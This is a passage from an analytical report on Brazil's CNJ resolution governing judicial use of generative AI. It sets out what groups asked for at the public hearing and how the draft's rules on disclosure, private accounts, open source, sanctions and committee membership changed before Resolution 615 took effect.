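Data Privacy Brasil supported the draft's combination of risk levels and rights, but thought the CNJ's proposed committee had too central a role. It wanted the resolution to encourage courts to set up their own committees, which would include court administrators, lawyers, technology specialists and users of the systems. The committees would share experience, and the CNJ would coordinate them. State and regional courts had no seats of their own on the proposed national committee, so setting up their own committees would have given them a larger part in governance.

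The organisation also wanted experts from several disciplines, regular public consultations and open hearings, with a particular effort to reach vulnerable groups and people directly affected by the courts' AI. The single hearing, which gave speakers one week to register, fell far short of this.

Data Privacy Brasil began its legal argument with informational due process, which adapts due process of law to the handling of people's data and is meant to keep exchanges of information between citizens and the state fair and transparent. From this principle, it inferred that people must be able to understand and contest decisions that AI has influenced. It also invoked the guarantee of the natural judge, as Ribeiro had in his petition, but it accepted AI as an aid under continuous human supervision, whereas he had sought a ban. It was also concerned about software that assigns cases to judges,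 which Ribeiro's request had not covered. A predictive model that steers certain cases to certain judges may undermine the impartial allocation that the guarantee protects.

The organisation asked the CNJ to define two terms used in the risk categories. "Conclusive judgments" were high risk, while supporting texts for "judicial acts" were low risk. It also asked for objective criteria for each level but did not list them.

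Data Privacy Brasil also wanted courts to assess the impact of LLMs and document human supervision, whatever the risk level. This request might have done more to solve the problem, because less would have depended on whether a judge was using a chatbot to draft or to decide. But a court would have had to do a full assessment even for a tool that only tidied its prose, and it would have needed information that only the supplier had. Data Privacy Brasil therefore also asked that developers cooperate with courts in these assessments.

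The organisation published its contribution in March 2025, after the plenary vote, and cited a web page it had consulted that February. The published version may be more polished or detailed than what the working group received.

FENAJUD wanted every court to have a stronger committee, with workers holding at least a third of the seats, and no AI project going ahead without the committee's approval. This would have given workers a formal say that the draft did not, though they could not have blocked a project alone. FENAJUD also wanted courts to report on how AI would affect jobs and to publicly name a person responsible for each system. To support these requests, Silveira cited an estimate that 40% of jobs in emerging economies were exposed to AI. Exposure includes jobs that AI might change or assist, so the figure does not predict how many court workers would lose their jobs.

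### Foreign companies and the courts' data

Three of the invited speakers came from companies. Patrícia Florissi of Google Cloud spoke on the development of generative AI in the justice system, Gustavo Zaniboni of Ananque Sistemas Inteligentes on the need for precision in regulating AI, and Camila Achiuti of Mastertech on fair and equitable AI. The titles of their talks do not show what they thought of the draft's rules on contracts or training data. Google had an interest in both because it sells cloud services and AI models.

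Silveira argued that a few companies controlled the infrastructure on which AI depends. He cited figures for 2021 in which Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba, Google and Huawei had 81.2% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure. FENAJUD asked the CNJ to:

- forbid courts to store data outside Brazilian jurisdiction;
- prevent foreign-controlled companies from training AI on the judiciary's strategic or sensitive data;
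- keep such data out of the hands of transnational companies with well-known economic, political or geopolitical interests in Brazil;
- make digital and data sovereignty a principle of the resolution.

In the draft's preamble, the CNJ (2024) had already listed threats to national sovereignty among the risks of generative AI. FENAJUD's proposals would have turned that concern into restrictions on suppliers. The third could have excluded a foreign company even if it stored everything in Brazil.

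Silveira acknowledged that there were significant obstacles to building an advanced LLM. He put the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 78 million dollars and Google's Gemini Ultra at 191 million. He favoured open technologies running on infrastructure distributed across Brazil, which would be cheaper than training such a model from scratch. FENAJUD also wanted courts to calculate the energy use and carbon footprint of their AI at least every three years.

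Data Privacy Brasil made narrower requests: a ban on using courts' data to develop new models, and mandatory training in the limits and risks of LLMs for judges and suppliers' staff. A court could have met those conditions while using a foreign supplier, if the supplier agreed to them and the court could check that it complied.

### What the courts wanted

Several courts sent speakers. Aline Osório of the Supreme Federal Court spoke on balancing risks and costs, Roberto Freitas of the Federal District's court on the responsibility of users, Eunice Prado of Pernambuco's court on handling incidents, and Samuel Meira Brasil of Espírito Santo's court on the opportunities and risks of generative AI. The titles of their talks do not include specific requests. The minutes from Rio are more informative, but they record a committee's discussion before the hearing, and its members may have said something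 different in public.

TJRJ was developing ASSIS, a generative AI assistant for trial judges. Haab thought its functions fitted the low-risk category for texts that support judicial acts, but a broad reading of "conclusive judgments" could make some functions high risk. Criscia Curty de Freitas Lopes, a judge representing the state judges' association, argued that ASSIS should be low risk. She said the court would have to re-examine its whole governance process if the broad reading prevailed.

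The court had reason to worry, because ASSIS combined its own components with others from Microsoft. Haab said that TJRJ could neither control Microsoft's components nor see whether they met the safeguards for high-risk systems, so it would need to work with the company. The committee seems to have overlooked the greater danger that the draft prohibited courts from using contracted LLMs for high-risk purposes. If Microsoft supplied the language model, this ban could have stopped any ASSIS function rated high-risk.

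The committee also wanted clearer instructions. Capanema said that the CNJ should explain how to carry out the preliminary risk assessment and pointed out that it had not regulated how to do an algorithmic impact assessment. Haab wanted details of what courts had to deposit in Sinapses, since the duty began when a project opened. Without waiting for answers, the committee gave an official ten days to prepare an impact assessment and a data protection report for ASSIS.

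Lopes proposed an express ban on suppliers using judges' prompts to profile them. Judges who explain a case to a chatbot may reveal how they reason, and Haab agreed that someone with enough prompts could reconstruct how a judge decides. A company or litigant with such a profile could try to predict the judge's rulings or tailor arguments to that judge.

Her concern was hard to reconcile with the court's own practice. The draft required contracted systems to offer the option of not storing prompts and of deleting their history. ASSIS kept the history and offered neither option. Haab defended this because auditors needed the record and the court used it to improve the prompts. Deleting prompts would protect judges from profiling but would make it harder to find out how AI had contributed to a disputed ruling.

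## How did the text change after the hearing, and who changed it?

Between September and December 2024, the working group gave judges and courts more freedom. It dropped the compulsory footnote, made it easier to use private chatbot accounts and replaced punishment for breaches with monitoring. In February 2025, CNJ councillors gave lawyers, prosecutors and public defenders more access to information about the courts' systems, but took away the votes that earlier versions had given them on the AI committee. The text changed slightly again between the plenary's vote and publication in March. Few of the main changes match a known request from the hearing, and some went against what speakers asked for.

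### The four versions

The group approved its revised text on 12 December, and the CNJ (2024) put it on its website. The text was now a complete resolution that would replace Resolution 332, with the lists of high-risk and low-risk uses in an annex.

| Point | September draft | December text | Voted text | Resolution 615 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in a ruling | Compulsory footnote | Judge's choice, plus an automatic internal log | Same | Same |
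| Private accounts | Barred unless the committee authorised them | Allowed where the court offers no tool tailored to the judiciary | Same | Same |
| Committee's power over market tools | Authorise | Ban or limit | Assess suitability | Same |
| Open-source software | Preferred | On an equal footing with market tools | Same | Same |
| Deposit of systems in Sinapses | Compulsory | Source code and data exempt if licences restrict sharing | Same | Same |
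| Breaches of the rule | Investigation and, where appropriate, punishment | Monitoring "without disciplinary character" | Same | Same |
| Adverse events | Report, with no deadline | Report within 72 hours | Same | Same |
| Full members of the committee | 12 | 13 | 15, some without a vote | 14, some without a vote |

The group's reasons for these changes are unclear. The preamble to the December text refers to a report by the group, but neither that report nor the written opinion that Bandeira de Mello, the rapporteur, presented to the plenary is readily available. The causes therefore have to be inferred from who wanted each change and when it appeared.

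### Disclosure

Article 19 of the December text lets judges choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped write it. The court's internal system must record the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The September draft had also included a separate duty to label anything that AI had produced automatically. The group weakened this duty by moving the labels to the system's logs, where litigants would not normally see them.

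No speaker is known to have asked for this change, and Data Privacy Brasil had wanted litigants to learn more about the use of AI. The new rule is closer to the foreign practice that Maranhão had described in the survey report, which may help explain the change. So may a new passage in Article 1, which says that transparency must not harm the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions. The members may have feared that losing parties would use a footnote to attack rulings. That risk is real, but a litigant who does not know that a judge used a chatbot has little reason to check whether it misled the judge.

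The log also misses what a judge types into a personal ChatGPT account, because a court can automatically record only what happens in its own system. The group required judges to report their use of such accounts periodically to the local *corregedoria*, the office that oversees judges' conduct. The councillors later changed the recipient to the court itself, but the CNJ still depends on judges to report their own use.

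### Private accounts

The September draft made court-supplied access the rule and private accounts the exception. In December the group made court-supplied access only preferable. A judge or employee could sign up for a private tool if the court did not offer one "specifically trained and personalised" for the judiciary. A court that had bought a general chatbot for its staff might not meet this standard, so its staff could arguably keep using their own accounts.

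Most of the conditions from September remained, but nobody had to verify them before a judge opened an account. The group also removed "sensitive" data, which in Brazilian law includes data on health and religion, from the material that users could not enter without safeguards. It made the text stricter in one respect, by expressly prohibiting the use of private accounts for high-risk tasks.

No one at the hearing is known to have asked for this change either. A more likely explanation comes from the CNJ's survey, which found that very few users had mainly used a tool from their court. A strict ban would therefore have been hard to enforce and would have left many of them without a tool. The change would also fit Bandeira de Mello's wish to leave courts free to innovate.

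### Open source and source code

Resolution 332 had favoured open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, and the September draft kept that preference. The December text allowed either commercial or open-source tools, provided that they met conditions such as avoiding dependence on a particular technology. Commercial tools also had to be adaptable to local needs.

The group also made it easier to use products whose code is secret. Auditors would not need unrestricted access to the source code if there were other controls over data and automated decisions. When a licence restricted sharing, a court could leave the code and databases out of Sinapses and list the components, versions and suppliers instead. Courts could therefore register tools built on commercial LLMs, though the audits would be less thorough.

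FENAJUD had favoured open technologies, so the change went against its position. Suppliers such as Google stood to benefit, but it is unclear what their speakers asked for. Courts that relied on commercial components, as Rio's did for ASSIS, also had a practical reason to want the change. But Bandeira de Mello had complained in 2023, before the hearing, that Resolution 332 restricted purchases from private companies too much. His own view therefore explains the change at least as well as anything said at the hearing.

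### Breaches and adverse events

Under the September draft, breaking the rule could lead to an investigation and punishment. The December text removed the threat of punishment. Its Article 40 put the new committee in charge of monitoring breaches but gave it no disciplinary role. The committee could still report faults to the competent body, so a judge who misused a chatbot could still be disciplined.

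No speaker is known to have requested this change. Judges were the largest bloc in the working group and had an obvious interest in it, but there is also a reasonable argument that people who fear punishment tend to hide their mistakes, and the committee needed courts to report theirs.

The group made the reporting duty stricter by setting a deadline of 72 hours after a court identifies an adverse event. It defined these events as incidents that harm the system's operation, data security or the provision of services. A ruling that cites an invented precedent could count as harm to services, but the group did not say so. Eunice Prado of Pernambuco's court had spoken about handling incidents and may have suggested a deadline. The group could also have copied it from the European Union's data protection regulation, which sets the same period for reporting data breaches.

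### Changes closer to requests from the hearing

Several less prominent changes in December match what participants wanted. Data Privacy Brasil had proposed oversight committees in each court, and the new text required courts to name people or internal committees to supervise their systems. The organisation had also wanted more consultation, and the national committee would now have to consult courts, outside experts and civil society when it set governance standards. State and regional courts, judges' associations and training schools gained seats on the committee, while the four superior courts lost their guaranteed places.

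Other changes address concerns raised at the TJRJ committee's meeting on the draft. Haab had asked what courts had to deposit in Sinapses. The group listed the minimum information for a low-risk system and let courts wait to deposit it until just before they put the system into service. Capanema had wanted instructions for assessing risk. The group allowed the national committee to write them, and the councillors later required it to do so.

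Lopes had proposed banning suppliers from using judges' prompts to profile the judges. In December the group extended the limits on suppliers of private accounts to data "inferred" from what users entered, which would include a profile of how a judge decides. But it did not add this wording to the article on tools that courts buy under contract, the kind of tool that had prompted her concern.

These are the changes most likely to have come from the hearing, but the evidence is circumstantial because other courts or members of the working group could have raised the same points. Rio's speakers also may not have repeated in public what their committee had discussed.

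The group did not define "conclusive judgments", as Data Privacy Brasil had asked. It slightly narrowed the low-risk category for drafting by requiring the judge to give instructions, which should exclude cases where a judge asks for a ruling without saying how to decide. But it moved other uses out of the high-risk category. Establishing and interpreting facts was now high risk only when the question was whether they amounted to a crime or similar offence. Finding relevant precedents became expressly low risk, although Caballero and colleagues had classed such a tool as high risk. The group also limited the ban on predicting crime to predictions used to justify judicial decisions. A system that predicts further attacks on a domestic violence victim might therefore be lawful if judges do not base their rulings on it.

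### The plenary debate and vote

Bandeira de Mello presented the proposal at one session, and the plenary approved it unanimously at the next, on 18 February 2025. According to *CNJ aprova resolução regulamentando o uso da IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), a CNJ news report reprinted in the Revista Eletrônica do Tribunal Regional do Trabalho do Paraná, councillors suggested changes until the last moment and added material on digital sovereignty, digital literacy, budgets, accessibility and audits, among other subjects.

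That list is not a reliable guide to what was new, because it includes public security, and the December text already exempted justified public security work from the high-risk category for biometric monitoring. Comparing the December text with the version that the CNJ put to the vote shows more reliably what changed.

**Access for lawyers and prosecutors.** If there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, the OAB, prosecutors and other entitled bodies may see its impact assessment and petition the committee to consider an audit. The OAB, prosecutors, public defenders and government lawyers also gained access to audit reports, monitoring reports and system settings. Where possible, courts were to involve the public, particularly the OAB, prosecutors and defenders, in impact assessments.

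Maíra Fernandes of IBCCRIM had called for tools that outsiders could audit, so the hearing may have contributed. But the working group could have added these rights in December and did not. The plenary's membership changed in the meantime. The voted text contains a stray note crediting one recital to "Cons Ulisses e Terto", the councillors Ulisses Rabaneda and Marcello Terto, whose full names appear in a bulletin that the CNJ (2025) issued in March. Both are lawyers and hold the two seats reserved for the OAB, which were vacant in June 2024. The CNJ's *Ata da 1ª Sessão Ordinária de 2025* (2025) records a swearing-in of councillors, almost certainly these two.

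The recital called for "full transparency and publicity" in the use of generative AI and added due process and properly reasoned decisions to the values that use had to respect. The other proposals by the OAB's nominees are unclear. It is reasonable to suspect that they were behind the OAB's new rights, which appeared after they arrived. If they tried to restore the footnote, they failed. The plenary called for full transparency in the preamble, but in Article 19 it let judges decide whether to disclose their use of generative AI.

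The plenary gave the committee's two places for AI and information technology specialists to two representatives of civil society, preferably with expertise in technology, AI governance or human rights. Normally, one of the two would be a full member and the other an alternate. The plenary also denied a vote to the representatives of civil society, the OAB, prosecutors and public defenders. If the other categories divide their places equally between full members and alternates, ten of the fourteen full members in the final rule can vote, all of them from the CNJ, the courts or judges' organisations.

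The source of this change is clearer. According to the CNJ's news report, the committee's membership, operation and powers changed because of a joint submission by the CNJ's presidency and five councillors, whom it does not name. Nobody is known to have asked for voice without a vote at the hearing. Participants had instead asked for a stronger role, as in FENAJUD's proposal that workers hold a third of the seats on each court's committee. The most likely motive for the joint submission was to keep decisions about the courts' technology within the judiciary.

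The same submission seems to have weakened the committee's power over market tools. The September text required judges to get the committee's permission to use private accounts, and the December text let it ban or limit a tool already in use. The plenary limited the committee to assessing whether using a tool was suitable. But the plenary kept a paragraph setting out when the committee may ban or limit a tool, which refers back to the power the plenary had removed. A supplier could argue that the committee can no longer ban anything, and the committee could reply that the paragraph would be meaningless if that were true.

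The plenary banned systems that profile people to justify labour rulings. A court could not, for example, reject a worker's claim because software had found that people with a similar record tend to bring weak cases. The ban does not match any known request from the hearing. FENAJUD had spoken for workers there, but about the jobs of court staff. The constitution reserves three of the CNJ's seats for members of the labour courts, and one of those members is a plausible source of the ban.

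Companies that provide AI, storage or data processing to the courts must obey Brazilian law and court orders, and their contracts must allow termination if they do not. This is the closest the plenary came to meeting FENAJUD's demands on digital sovereignty, but it did not require courts to keep their data in Brazil or exclude foreign suppliers. The clause may have been prompted more by the Supreme Federal Court's dispute with the social network X than by FENAJUD's demands. The court suspended X in August 2024 after it defied court orders.

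### Edits after the vote

Barroso told the plenary that corrections and updates would still be possible until the rule took effect. The text that the CNJ published in its official gazette on 14 March differs in several places from the one the plenary voted on, and it is unclear who made these edits.

The most important change is in the list of banned systems. The voted text prohibited any system that did not allow humans to review both its results and the data it used, including during training. Read literally, that would have banned ChatGPT and most other commercial LLMs, because their developers do not let courts examine the training data. The published rule requires only that humans can review the results. The change may have corrected an oversight, since the rule is now consistent with the articles that allow judges to use such tools, but it also removed a safeguard that had been in every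 version since September.

Other edits also relaxed courts' duties. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs only "whenever technically possible", and the same qualification now applies to correcting systems that are not transparent enough. The voted text had included the OAB, prosecutors and defenders in preparing an impact assessment, but under the edited text they would follow the assessment and see the reports. The number of full committee members was corrected from fifteen to fourteen by 10 March, when the CNJ gave the new number in its bulletin.

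The bulletin, an unofficial summary, also shows how difficult the risk categories are to apply. It lists detecting contradictions in testimony as one way AI can help a judge. Under the annex, weighing witness evidence is high risk, so a judge could not use an external LLM for it. To let judges use one to detect contradictions, the CNJ would have to treat that task as something less than weighing the evidence, and the annex does not explain the difference.

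### Resolution 615 in force

The resolution took effect in mid-July 2025, 120 days after publication. Courts had until March 2026 to adapt systems they were already developing or using. The CNJ named the committee's members only in August 2025, so for the first weeks no committee could receive reports of adverse events or write the guidelines on assessing risk. A manual of good practice, which every version since September had required, followed in 2026.

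By then judges' use of AI had risen sharply, according to CNJ data that Motta reported that year. The low disclosure rate in the same data does not show how the compulsory footnote would have worked, since some judges might have ignored it. Disclosure was still optional for judges when Queiroz described the rules in 2026.
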